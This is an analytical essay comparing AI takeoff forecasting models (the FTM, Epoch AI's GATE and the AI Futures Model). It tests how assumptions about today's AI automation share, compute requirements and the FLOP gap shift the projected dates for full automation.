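The commenter who favoured a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP was the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who ran the FTM in 2023 with that figure and a gap of 2 OOMs. He had used the same requirement two years earlier for a written scenario of the near future. He also suggested doubling the returns to software research to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better. In his simulation, AI automated 4 percent of AI R&D tasks in 2024, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. The 4 percent followed from the requirement and his other settings, and he didn't choose it himself.

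Kokotajlo's simulation and the 2025 update have similar research shares for 2024 (4 and 2.5 percent) and dates for full automation only months apart, even though their requirements differ by a factor of almost 700. The dates are close because two differences offset each other. Kokotajlo's narrower gap puts AI with a 4 percent share only 2.8 OOMs from full automation, about half as far as in the update, but effective compute grew much more slowly in the 2023 version of the FTM.

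Faster growth is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's low requirement. If effective compute was 10²⁷ at the end of 2024 and has grown twelvefold a year since, it is now about 1.4 × 10²⁹, nearly half of the 3 × 10²⁹ that Kokotajlo's settings require for full automation. On the FTM's curve with a gap of 2, AI would already be able to do about 86 percent of the economy's tasks, but the evidence for late 2026 supports only 1 to 10 percent. Either Kokotajlo's requirement is far too low, or these estimates of effective compute are far too high.

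### Comparing the predictions with events

In the update's central scenario, AI could automate very roughly 10 percent of AI R&D tasks by the end of 2025, and the leading companies' revenue would rise three- to tenfold during the year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled, within that range. The aggressive scenario predicted an increase of about tenfold or more, which didn't happen. It also predicted that AI would soon do most of the research behind some papers in mathematics and computer science, and in mathematics this came true in 2026. But it put full automation at the end of 2026, which is now weeks away, and AI can't do anything close to all cognitive tasks.

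The central scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 have a mixed record. The author expected most of society to recognise AI's potential this year and investment to surge. Investment has surged, if anything by more than the author expected. The scenario has companies training the best models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build, and the author later agreed that they would cost more.

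The author also expected companies to trust AI with strong first drafts of academic research and financial models, which people would then refine. Epoch AI's trials on its own work suggest that this was too optimistic for research articles. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators can't confirm or rule out the predicted mass layoffs in some industries, because such layoffs could happen without changing measures of the whole economy.

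The predicted share matters most for the forecast. The author expected AI to automate at least 20 percent of AI R&D tasks by the end of 2026, and elsewhere in the update put cognitive automation in 2026 at 30 percent. The FTM's curve gives a similar figure: with a requirement of 5 × 10³² FLOP and twelvefold growth, AI would now be able to do about 28 percent of tasks. That is well above the 1 to 10 percent that the evidence supports for the economy as a whole, but it could be nearly right for research. If AI can do twice as large a share of research as of the economy, its research share is between 2 and 20 percent.

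Repeating the update's calculation with current figures raises the requirement to about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, roughly 200 times the update's figure. This uses effective compute of 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a share of 5 percent and a gap of 4, which give a distance of 5.4 OOMs. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, full automation arrives at the end of 2031. The same calculation for late 2024, with a share of 2.5 percent, gave spring 2030, so the projected wait has shortened only from 5.3 years to 5.0 in two years. Using a research share of 10 percent for 2026, which is closer to what the author measured, gives a wait of 4.5 years and a date in mid-2031.

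The date keeps receding because, with a fixed gap, the calculated distance depends only on the share. As long as the share is a few percent, that distance will be between 5 and 6 OOMs, however much compute developers used to reach that share. If 2 OOMs of growth raised the share by only a few points, the curve is probably flatter at the bottom than the FTM assumes, or the gap is wider than 4 OOMs.

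Other forecasters have nevertheless moved towards earlier dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, reported slightly earlier dates in its second-quarter update. Redwood expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take a person years, if the results were easy and cheap to check and the work needed little original thinking. AI could improve that much on such tasks without greatly increasing its share of the whole economy. Even so, Redwood's estimate is below the 50 percent that a central date of late 2028 would suggest, and it covers only AI R&D, which AI will probably automate before the rest of the economy.

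## Checking the shape of the curve below 20 percent

The FTM's curve may rise too quickly below 20 percent, where all the plausible starting shares for late 2026 lie. With a gap of 4 OOMs, the roughly 2 OOMs of growth since late 2024 would be enough to take AI from its first task to the 20 percent threshold. The FTM has no separate input for this part of the curve and sets its length to half the compute gap, so an error there affects every distance calculated from today's share.

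### Why Davidson made the lower stretch short

A trend that Davidson used for another purpose supports his guess that the lower stretch is at least as long as the gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites estimates that AI's value to the economy was doubling about every two years, while the largest training runs grew by about 1 OOM in the same time. Getting from 1 to 20 percent takes 4.3 doublings, so on this trend the lower stretch would be about 4.3 OOMs long, compared with 1.9 on the FTM's curve. Counting algorithmic progress as well would make the trend's estimate longer.

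More recent figures give a distance that falls between these two. If the share of tasks AI can do grew three- to fourfold a year, roughly as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024 and 2025, it would go from 1 to 20 percent in 2.2 to 2.7 years. If effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, that is a distance of 2.6 to 3.3 OOMs. But revenue also grows when customers start using what AI could already do, so the true distance is probably longer.

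Davidson chose the shorter stretch so that users could combine a wide gap with a low full-automation requirement without overstating what 2022 AI could do. He expected other shapes to change the results "somewhat" and suggested testing some, such as a log-normal distribution. But he suspected that the size of the gap mattered much more than the shape.

This reason doesn't apply to his default settings. With a requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of 4, a lower stretch of 4 OOMs puts the first task at 10²⁸ FLOP, about 3,000 times the compute of the largest training run of 2022. The longer stretch also fits the present better. If effective compute is now about 10²⁹ FLOP, the longer stretch gives AI a share of about 4 percent, close to the best estimate of 5 percent, while the FTM's curve gives zero.

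Even with the longer stretch, AI would not learn its first task until around the start of 2026. That is too late, because AI agents were already completing a few freelance projects to a client's standard in October 2025. A stretch of 5 OOMs would move the first task to the start of 2025 and put today's share at about 7 percent, which is also within the plausible range. So there is a reasonable case that the lower stretch is longer than the gap, as Davidson thought possible.

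### How harder last tasks make the first tasks easier

A critic who examined the FTM's code found another problem. If a forecaster raises the estimate of the compute needed for the hardest tasks but leaves the estimate for the 20 percent threshold unchanged, the FTM lowers the compute needed for the easiest tasks.

The forecaster might have a good reason for such a change. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI, with AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II. The two are of similar size, but GPT-1 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and AlphaStar about 2 × 10²³. AlphaStar was trained using reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, and Davidson thinks this usually takes several OOMs more compute than training a language model of the same size. A forecaster could conclude that language models will be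 enough to automate the first 20 percent of tasks, but that some of the remaining tasks will need very large amounts of reinforcement learning. This reasoning is not evidence about how hard it is to automate the easiest tasks, such as routine emails.

To enter this view in the FTM, the forecaster raises the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, which leaves the 20 percent threshold at 10³². But the stretch below 20 percent is half as long as the gap, so it grows from 2 OOMs to 3.5, and the threshold for the first task falls from 10³⁰ to 10²⁸·⁵. The threshold for the wake-up in investment, at 6 percent of tasks, falls by 1 OOM. When the critic ran the model with these settings, wake-up came about 2.5 years sooner, as expected, since effective compute grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year under the FTM's original settings and so takes about 2.5 years to grow by 1 OOM.

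We can see how general the problem is by writing wake-up in terms of the requirement T and the gap G, both in OOMs:

wake-up = T − 1.33 × G

Adding 1 OOM to both T and G leaves the 20 percent threshold unchanged but lowers wake-up by 0.33 OOMs. Wake-up can come sooner even when the thresholds for 20 percent and full automation both rise. The critic started from Kokotajlo's settings (a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ and a gap of 2) and raised the requirement to 10³³ and the gap to 5. This raises the 20 percent threshold by half an OOM and full automation by 3.5, but lowers wake-up by almost half an OOM.

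Someone could also run into this problem by following Davidson's advice. One objection to the FTM is that the economy will create new tasks that AI can't do. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that users who expect this should include the new tasks in the full-automation requirement and increase how much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. If a user raises the requirement for this reason and widens the gap to keep the 20 percent threshold in place, today's easy tasks will become easier to automate in the FTM only because the economy might create hard ones later.

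### A curve that keeps the early tasks in place

The critic wrote a replacement that sets the lower requirements as fractions of the 20 percent requirement. Automating the first task takes 1 percent of the compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks, automating 5 percent of tasks takes 3.7 percent of it, and automating 10 percent of tasks takes 13.9 percent. These fractions come from Davidson's default settings, so the two curves are identical when the requirement is 10³⁶ and the gap is 4, but they differ with other gaps. The table gives the effective compute needed for each share, in OOMs.

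| Share of tasks | Both curves, T = 36 and G = 4 | FTM's curve, T = 39 and G = 7 | Replacement curve, T = 39 and G = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 30.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| 5% | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 10% | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 100% | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The replacement also changes the curve above 20 percent. It sets the requirement for 50 percent of tasks to a weighted average of the 20 and 100 percent requirements, with a weight of about 0.5 percent on the higher one. Because the average uses FLOP, not OOMs, the higher requirement dominates when the gap is wide, despite its small weight. In the last column, the requirement for 50 percent of tasks is 1.7 OOMs higher than on the FTM's curve. Differences between the two curves' results therefore don't come only from the tasks below 20 percent.

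The critic compared the curves in two scenarios, both starting from Davidson's default settings. In one, the last tasks turn out to need 3 more OOMs of compute, as in the table. On the FTM's curve, AI then reaches the 20 percent threshold sooner than before, even though the compute needed for that threshold hasn't changed, because investment ramps up and AI starts helping with research earlier. Going from 20 percent to full automation takes about 8.6 years. On the replacement curve, the dates of the earlier milestones don't change, and the transition takes 11 years. Part of the extra 2.4 years probably comes from the higher compute requirement for 50 percent of tasks.

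In the other story, the 20 percent threshold stays at 10³² FLOP, but a new technique then takes AI from there to full automation with almost no extra compute, so the gap between the two is close to 0 OOMs. The critic had in mind something like chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out intermediate steps.

| Result of the new technique | FTM's curve | Replacement curve |
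|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | 3 years later | Unchanged |
| Full automation | A little over 1 year sooner | 3.4 years sooner |
| Time from 20 percent to full automation | Just over 9 months | About 0.1 years longer |

On the FTM's curve, shrinking the gap to zero moves every task to 10³² FLOP, so AI can't do any of the tasks until it has enough training compute to do them all. Investors have no early successes to respond to, so progress towards 10³² FLOP is slower. The replacement curve leaves the compute requirements of the early tasks unchanged, so investment accelerates on the original schedule. This seems much closer to the scenario the critic wanted to test, since a technique that nobody has discovered yet shouldn't make existing AI less useful.

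A small gap may not be the best way to represent a sudden discovery. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also thought a new technique might take AI rapidly to full automation, but described this as a jump in software progress. If a technique is worth 4 OOMs of compute, a forecaster could leave the curve alone and add 4 OOMs to effective compute on the day of the discovery. The early tasks would then stay in place on either curve. But the reviewer doubted that a compute multiplier could fully describe such a technique, because it changes how a model uses its training as well as reducing the compute that training needs.

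### Whether easy and hard tasks spread out together

Davidson replied to the critic that, other things equal, if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they are probably more bunched below it too. Evidence of a narrow gap would then also be evidence of a short stretch below 20 percent, and using a curve without that connection would lose information. The critic accepted this as a drawback of the replacement curve, but answered that the model has a separate input for the gap because tasks may be more bunched at some levels of automation than at others. The critic offered the replacement to expose the assumption and didn't argue that everyone should adopt it.

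Which curve is better depends on why the gap is wide or narrow. Davidson's argument works well when the cause affects all tasks. For example, the *Takeoff speeds report* describes an economy with 100 basic tasks in which every job uses 90 of them. Companies can't rearrange a job around AI until AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, it is almost useless in every job until it can do nearly 90 of the 100, and then it becomes useful in most jobs at about the same time. Such difficulties with partial automation would shorten both stretches.

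The argument is weaker when the cause affects only the hardest tasks. One of Davidson's reasons for expecting a wide gap is a need for training on long projects, which would not spread out the easy tasks. The FTM's rule is therefore least convincing for wide gaps, where it also moves the early tasks furthest.

The effect of the starting share depends on the curve. On the FTM's curve, raising the share from 1 to 10 percent with a fixed gap shortens the distance to full automation by 0.26 OOMs if the gap is 1 and by 2.1 OOMs if it is 8. On the replacement curve, the same change shortens the distance by 1 OOM whatever the gap is. Uncertainty about the gap also matters a little less on the replacement curve. With a share of 5 percent, gaps from 1 to 8 put full automation 2.4 to 9.4 OOMs away on that curve, compared with 1.4 to 10.9 on the FTM's.

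Neither curve tests Davidson's own guess about the length of the lower stretch. At a gap of 4, both make it 2 OOMs.

### A starting share of 5 percent with a longer lower stretch

To see how much the length of the curve below 20 percent matters, suppose AI can do 5 percent of tasks today and the gap is 4 OOMs. On the FTM's curve, 5 percent is 1.4 OOMs below the 20 percent threshold. If the part of the curve below the threshold is as long as the gap and keeps the same shape, every distance on it doubles, so AI is 2.9 OOMs below the threshold.

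A longer lower stretch could also be a reason to use a narrower gap. The reviewer argues that the relevant distance is from the easiest useful task to the hardest, and some of Davidson's evidence seems closer to measuring that than the distance from 20 to 100 percent. In an extrapolation of how GPT models improve with scale, for instance, the first test to pass a score of 90 percent did so 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. With a gap of 4, the FTM's whole curve covers 6 OOMs. If the evidence supports a total of 6 and the two stretches are equal, each is 3 OOMs long, as shown in the last column of the table. The years assume constant growth of 1.2 OOMs a year and leave out the automation feedback.

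| | Lower stretch half the gap, G = 4 | Lower stretch equal to the gap, G = 4 | Lower stretch equal to the gap, G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOMs to the 20 percent threshold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| OOMs to full automation | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Years to the 20 percent threshold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Years to full automation | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

With the gap fixed at 4 OOMs, the longer stretch delays both thresholds by about 14 months. This doubles the wait for the 20 percent threshold but adds only about a quarter to the wait for full automation. If the whole curve must fit into 6 OOMs, the 20 percent threshold comes about seven months later, but full automation comes slightly sooner. The reviewer would probably object to the narrower gap, because he treats comparisons between tests as a lower limit on the range of difficulty and thinks Davidson's gap may be too small.

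An accurate starting share also matters more with the longer stretch. With equal stretches and a gap of 4, each percentage point below 10 percent covers 0.23 OOMs instead of 0.11. Raising the share from 1 to 10 percent then brings both thresholds 2.1 OOMs closer, which is about 21 months at this speed, compared with 10 months on the FTM's curve.

Whether a longer lower stretch delays full automation depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If the observed share stays fixed, full automation arrives later. If the requirement and today's effective compute stay fixed instead, it arrives earlier, because the early tasks then need less compute. The critic also tried multipliers that made the lower stretch roughly as long as the upper one, to match Davidson's stated guess, and the projected dates moved a little over two years earlier.

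### Judging a published sensitivity test

Readers can check whether a published test that changes the gap also changes the requirement for automating 5 or 6 percent of tasks. If it does, the test has also changed an assumption about today's AI, and some of the effect on the dates comes from that assumption.

A reader can estimate the shift in wake-up without running the model. If the test kept the 20 percent threshold in place, wake-up moves by a third of an OOM for each OOM added to or removed from the gap. At the FTM's original speed of 0.4 OOMs a year, that is about ten months per OOM. The estimated shift is then 2.5 years for the critic's story about harder last tasks and 3.3 years for the story about a new technique, close to the simulated 2.5 and 3 years. At 1.2 OOMs a year, wake-up moves by only about three months per OOM.

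If the test instead holds the full-automation requirement in place, wake-up moves by 1.33 OOMs for each OOM of gap, and about a quarter of that change comes from the FTM's rule for easy tasks. Removing the rule would weaken Davidson's finding that a wider gap brings full automation sooner, but probably wouldn't reverse it.

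## Repeating the test in GATE

With the FTM's curve, a forecaster can use the share of tasks AI can do today to work out how far AI is from full automation. GATE's curve doesn't allow this, because it begins with a flat stretch and AI could be anywhere along it. In GATE, raising the starting share brings the 20 percent threshold a little closer and leaves the distance to full automation unchanged. Epoch AI hasn't published a run that varies only the starting share, so the distances below come from applying its published equations by hand.

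### A flat line followed by a straight one

*GATE* builds the curve from three inputs: the starting share (s, in percent), the full-automation requirement (T, in OOMs) and the spread (W), which is the number of OOMs over which the share climbs from s to 100 percent. If E is effective compute in OOMs, then

share = s, when E is below T − W

share = s + (100 − s) × (E − T + W) ÷ W, when E is between T − W and T

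share = 100, when E is above T

AI learns no new tasks until E reaches T − W. After that, each extra OOM adds the same number of percentage points.

E includes thinking time as well as training. GATE assumes that up to 5 OOMs of extra computing power at run time can replace training compute, at a rate of 2 OOMs for 1. This adds 2.5 OOMs to the largest training run, which GATE puts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 25.7 OOMs, at the start of 2025:

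E = 25.7 + 2.5 = 28.2

Users set the spread as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run to the requirement. The default fraction is 55 percent and the default requirement is 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, so

W = 0.55 × (36.5 − 25.7) = 5.94

The default curve passes through these points:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute, in OOMs | Training run needed, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (end of the flat stretch) | 30.6 | 28.1 |
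| 20% | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| 30% | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| 50% | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| 100% | 36.5 | 34.0 |

The compute gap from 20 to 100 percent is 5.3 OOMs. Epoch AI is inconsistent about where the spread starts. In the curve's equation, it starts at the end of the flat stretch, but in the formula for the 55 percent fraction, it starts at the 20 percent threshold, which would make the gap 5.9 OOMs. The calculations here follow the curve's equation.

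### Where the defaults come from

The requirement for full automation is a rough central estimate from Bio Anchors, and Epoch AI lets it range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute in terms of 2025 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same training would take 2.4 OOMs less compute by 2025. Using Cotra's estimate without adjusting it therefore makes full automation 2.4 OOMs harder than she estimated, which almost cancels the 2.5 OOMs that GATE adds for thinking time.

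In its documentation, Epoch AI bases the spread on studies suggesting that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. It assumes that a decade of scaling adds 5 OOMs, which would take the largest run to about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP and leave 6 of the original 10.8 OOMs, or 55 percent. The 5 OOMs figure is the weak point, because Epoch AI's recent measurements imply 7 OOMs a decade from training compute alone and about 12 with better algorithms, which is more than the whole distance to full automation. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is weak and allows fractions from 40 to 80 percent. The low end comes from researchers who think 2 OOMs could take AI from insignificance to half the economy, and the high end is based on automation beginning after 2 more OOMs.

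Epoch AI has two reasons for starting with 10 percent of tasks automated. Spending on computing had reached about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, and in GATE's production function that corresponds to computers doing about 10 percent of tasks. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo also found a net change of roughly 10 percent in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. Epoch AI allows a range of 5 to 20 percent. According to the documentation, the share also has to be above zero so that running AI has some value when the simulation begins.

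In a podcast episode about the model, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), the economist Seth Benzell says he has no idea where the 10 percent came from, and his fellow economist and co-host Andrey Fradkin suggests calculators. Fradkin's guess is close to the explanation in the GATE paper's appendix, where both of Epoch AI's reasons concern machines that existed before today's language models. The 10 percent is therefore a different quantity from the 1 to 10 percent that the evidence supports for AI in late 2026, even though the numbers overlap. A user who enters 5 percent because AI can now do 5 percent of cognitive tasks also lowers GATE's estimate of what older computers do.

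The 2.5 OOMs for thinking time are uncertain too. An economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI wanted a clearer justification of the trade-off between training and running AI, and pointed out that the largest models usually cost the most to run. The paper cites evidence that replacing 1 OOM of training takes between 1 and 2 OOMs of extra computing power at run time. If the rate were 1 for 1, the addition would be 5 OOMs, and by the start of 2025 AI would already have passed the end of the flat stretch. Using that rate moves AI further along the curve than any plausible change in the starting share.

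### A larger share with everything else fixed

In the FTM, a forecaster who raises the share has to change either the gap or the requirement. In GATE, both the spread and the requirement can stay where they are. At the start of 2025, AI is 30.56 − 28.20 = 2.36 OOMs from the end of the flat stretch. With a starting share of 10 percent, the distance to the 20 percent threshold is

2.36 + 5.94 × (20 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 3.02 OOMs

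The same calculation for the other test values gives:

| Starting share | OOMs to the 20 percent threshold | OOMs to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 8.3 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 0 | 8.3 |

Raising the share from 1 to 10 percent brings the 20 percent threshold half an OOM closer, which is about five months at 1.2 OOMs a year. On the FTM's curve with a gap of 4, the same change shortened the distance by 0.9 to 1 OOM.

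In the last row, AI with a starting share of 19 percent is still 2.4 OOMs from the 20 percent threshold, while AI with a starting share of 20 percent has already reached it. At 1.2 OOMs a year, that one-percentage-point difference changes the arrival date by two years. The difference comes entirely from the flat stretch of the curve, which AI has to cross before it can learn anything new.

If effective compute has grown by 1.2 OOMs a year since the start of 2025, it has gained about 2.3 OOMs, so AI is only now reaching the end of the flat stretch. That seems late, since AI agents were already completing a few freelance projects in 2025.

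A user who updates the size of the largest run to start GATE from late 2026 could unintentionally make easy tasks harder to automate. The spread is a fraction of the remaining distance, so moving the largest run from 25.7 to 28.0 shrinks the spread to 4.7 OOMs and moves the end of the flat stretch from 30.6 to 31.8. To keep the curve in place, the user would have to raise the fraction from 55 to about 70 percent.

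### A larger share with the same compute gap

To repeat the FTM's fixed-gap test, suppose AI is exactly at the end of the flat stretch, roughly where the default settings put it today. On a straight line, the 80 percentage points from 20 to 100 percent cover the compute gap G, so each point covers G/80. Then

distance to full automation = (100 − s) × G/80

distance to the 20 percent threshold = (20 − s) × G/80

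The next table keeps the gap at GATE's default of 5.3 OOMs and lets the requirement change.

| Starting share | OOMs to the 20 percent threshold | OOMs to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 5.3 |

Raising the assumed starting level of automation from 1 to 10 percent now brings both thresholds 0.6 OOMs closer. On the FTM's curve with the same gap, it would bring them 1.4 OOMs closer, because that curve is shallower at the bottom.

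If the requirement stays fixed instead, full automation remains 5.9 OOMs away at every starting share, and the gap widens from 4.8 to 5.3 OOMs as the share rises from 1 to 10 percent. Forecasters who trust the gap and forecasters who trust the requirement would therefore disagree in GATE too, but their disagreement would affect the results less.

### A wider spread with the same share

The spread has a much larger effect. This table keeps the starting share at 10 percent and the requirement at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, and starts at the beginning of 2025.

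| FLOP gap fraction | Spread, in OOMs | OOMs to the 20 percent threshold | OOMs to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.3 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| 55% | 5.9 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 0.6 | 8.3 |

Across Epoch AI's range for the fraction, the 20 percent threshold moves by 3.8 OOMs, or a little over three years at 1.2 OOMs a year. That is about eight times the effect of raising the starting share from 1 to 10 percent. At a fraction of 80 percent, the flat stretch ends at 27.9 OOMs, which AI had already passed by the start of 2025, so the equation gives a starting share of 13.5 percent instead of the 10 percent the user entered.

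Benzell and Fradkin tried this in the online version of GATE. Lowering the fraction from 55 to 40 percent moved the surge in economic growth from 2027 to 2028 and made full automation arrive slightly later. The requirement hadn't changed, so the later date agrees with Davidson's finding that a narrower gap delays full automation. Fradkin found the model's sensitivity suspicious because "no one has a clue about this parameter".

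They also object that nothing justifies the curve's shape. They mistakenly call it a sigmoid, or S-curve, when the equation consists of straight lines. The objection still applies, because Epoch AI says it chose the shape for tractability and that any other function could replace it.

The table holds the requirement for full automation fixed, so a wider spread doesn't change how far away full automation is. If the requirement can move and AI is at the end of the flat stretch, each extra OOM in the gap puts full automation 1.1 OOMs further away at a starting share of 10 percent, compared with 1.2 OOMs on the FTM's curve.

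Changing the requirement in GATE also changes the gap between the 20 percent threshold and full automation, because the spread is a fraction of the distance to the requirement. Each OOM added to the requirement widens the gap by about half an OOM and moves the 20 percent threshold about half an OOM further away. Raising the requirement from 10³⁶·⁵ to 10⁴¹ FLOP moves full automation from 8.3 to 12.8 OOMs away and the 20 percent threshold from 3.0 to 5.3.

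### Investment without a wake-up

GATE has no wake-up point because its planner knows the whole automation curve from the start, including that AI will eventually be able to do everything. The planner therefore spends accordingly from the first year. Epoch AI's post announcing *GATE* reports that the model immediately invests 20 percent of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. The default settings put actual 2024 spending on computing hardware at about $200 billion.

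A higher starting share can change this spending immediately because there is more work for AI to do. Under the published equations, raising the share from 10 to 20 percent with the same stock of chips makes the part of world output spent on running AI eight or nine times as large. Each extra task needs more computing power, and because different tasks complement each other, AI labour becomes more valuable when it is spread more thinly. But if running AI starts at 0.1 percent of output, it is still below 1 percent after the increase. The planner invests mainly because AI could eventually replace most of the labour for which the world pays $50 trillion a year, and that potential gain is almost the same at either starting share.

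Adjustment costs weaken the response further. If g is the number of chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's default settings multiply the normal price of chips by

((1 + 2g)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8g

Expanding the chip stock by half in one year costs 3.75 times the normal price per chip. Doubling it costs 10 times the normal price, and tripling it costs 39 times. With the default starting stock, spending $20 trillion instead of $200 billion buys only about four times as many chips. If a higher starting share led the planner to double that $20 trillion, the number of new chips would rise by about a fifth.

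The planner also has to divide computing power between training and running AI. GATE starts with about 10²⁸ FLOP a year of available compute, 200 times as much as the largest training run used. If the planner devoted all of it to training, AI would cross the flat stretch in about 14 months without any new chips or better algorithms. A higher starting share has two opposing effects. AI earns more, which favours building chips, but using those chips for training sacrifices more output, because they can't also do the work that AI has already learned.

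Automation feedback is also weaker in GATE than in the FTM. Research in GATE depends on spending, so automation speeds it up mainly by making the world richer. Doubling the software research budget raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by only about 10 percent, and a hundredfold increase doesn't quite double the growth rate. GATE also caps total algorithmic improvement at 4 OOMs, and progress slows as algorithms approach that limit.

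### Published dates and growth rates

Epoch AI reports in its announcement that even under conservative assumptions, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Benzell gives the model's default date for full automation as 2035 or 2040. With the highest requirement the model allows, 10⁴¹ FLOP, he puts that date in the second half of the century.

The effect on the economy comes much sooner. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that annual growth in world output may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. In the default simulation, explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year, requires 50 to 70 percent automation. The same simulation projects that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

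They also ran an alternative called GATE B, which adds three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and people whose tasks are automated can't move to other work.

| | Default | GATE B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in world output | Over 20% a year at 30% automation | 12% a year at 40% automation |
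| When growth passes 30% a year | At 50 to 70% automation | Around full automation |

Investment responds less than growth does. Adding the research and investor obstacles, but not the one on workers, lowers first-year AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the difference. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that investors may know something the model leaves out.

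The production function shows why growth accelerates so early. Suppose AI labour becomes practically unlimited on every task AI can do, and people move to the remaining tasks. When AI goes from 10 to 30 percent of tasks, people who were spread over 90 percent of tasks can concentrate on 70 percent. With the same machines and buildings, output is multiplied by

(0.9 ÷ 0.7)^1.65 = 1.51

A 51 percent rise in output over two years is growth of 23 percent a year. If people can't change tasks, the exponent drops to 1 and output rises by only 29 percent, which is part of the reason growth is slower in GATE B. Starting from 20 percent automation instead of 10 also makes the output gain smaller. GATE adjusts its productivity level so that the simulation begins with today's output, so going from 20 to 30 percent automation raises output by 25 percent, compared with 51 percent for going from 10 to 30.

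In GATE B, unlike in the default run, the starting share affects when investors learn that full automation is possible. They learn this only once AI passes 30 percent of tasks. That happens 1.3 orders of magnitude after the end of the flat stretch if the starting share is 10 percent, and 0.7 orders of magnitude after it if the starting share is 20 percent.

The published dates also suggest that early OOMs take less time than later ones in GATE. Automating 30 percent of tasks requires 3.7 OOMs from the start of 2025, and the growth figures imply that the default simulation reaches or nearly reaches that level by about 2027. The remaining 4.6 OOMs take another 8 to 13 years. Removing an early OOM may therefore save only months in GATE, whereas it saves years in the FTM, where progress speeds up towards the end. This is another reason to expect the starting share to matter less in GATE.

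### Objections from both sides

Benzell and Fradkin think automation in GATE happens far too fast. Even with the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, Benzell got 10 percent growth in 2030, and he argued that a planning tool should allow for a future without a takeoff. They also criticise the model for treating manual work like any other task, when automating it would require replacing much of the world's equipment with robots.

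The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, had the opposite complaint. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than what he considered the median outcome, and he couldn't tell which inputs were responsible. He thought the model effectively ignored AI becoming faster or better at research than people, and suspected that no combination of settings would make up for this.

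Both objections concern what happens after AI reaches a given share, so changing the starting share wouldn't answer either of them. Greenblatt's objection matters more for the dates, because stronger help with research would make GATE behave more like the FTM. The economist who reviewed the model recommended publication but warned that its conclusions might be fragile, because it uses one fixed number for how well AI and human work complement each other, and this will probably change as AI improves.

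### Running the test on the website

Epoch AI considers the requirement, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research to be the most important inputs. The starting share is not on that list or in the documentation's table of automation settings, which contains only the requirement and the FLOP gap fraction.

Varying the starting share in GATE is likely to give coarse results. GATE calculates in steps of one year, so it can't reliably show the five-month difference between starting shares of 1 and 10 percent. It also divides AI's work into only 20 blocks of tasks, each covering 5 percent of the total, so a change of one or two percentage points might have no effect or an exaggerated one.

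The solver can introduce errors of its own. GATE has more than forty parameters, and Epoch AI later described its method for finding the planner's best choices as "some clunky variant of gradient descent", a technique that improves a guess in small steps and can stop before it reaches the best answer. In its earlier documentation, Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd, to see whether the result changes a lot. To check the starting share this way, a user could run GATE at 9, 10 and 11 percent before comparing 10 with 20 percent. If the dates for the three nearby values differ by several years, the solver is a more likely cause than the share.

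## Repeating the test in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model takes its starting level from software engineering at AI companies, where researchers can measure AI's help more directly than across the whole economy. In the first version, from December 2025, this level did not affect the estimated distance to the model's main milestone. Since August 2026 it has helped set that distance, and the available estimates put the milestone between 2027 and 2030.

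### How the present level fixes the coding curve

The main milestone in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. To qualify, an AI using 5 percent of the company's computing power must get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI. Later milestones include AI that can do all AI research and AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

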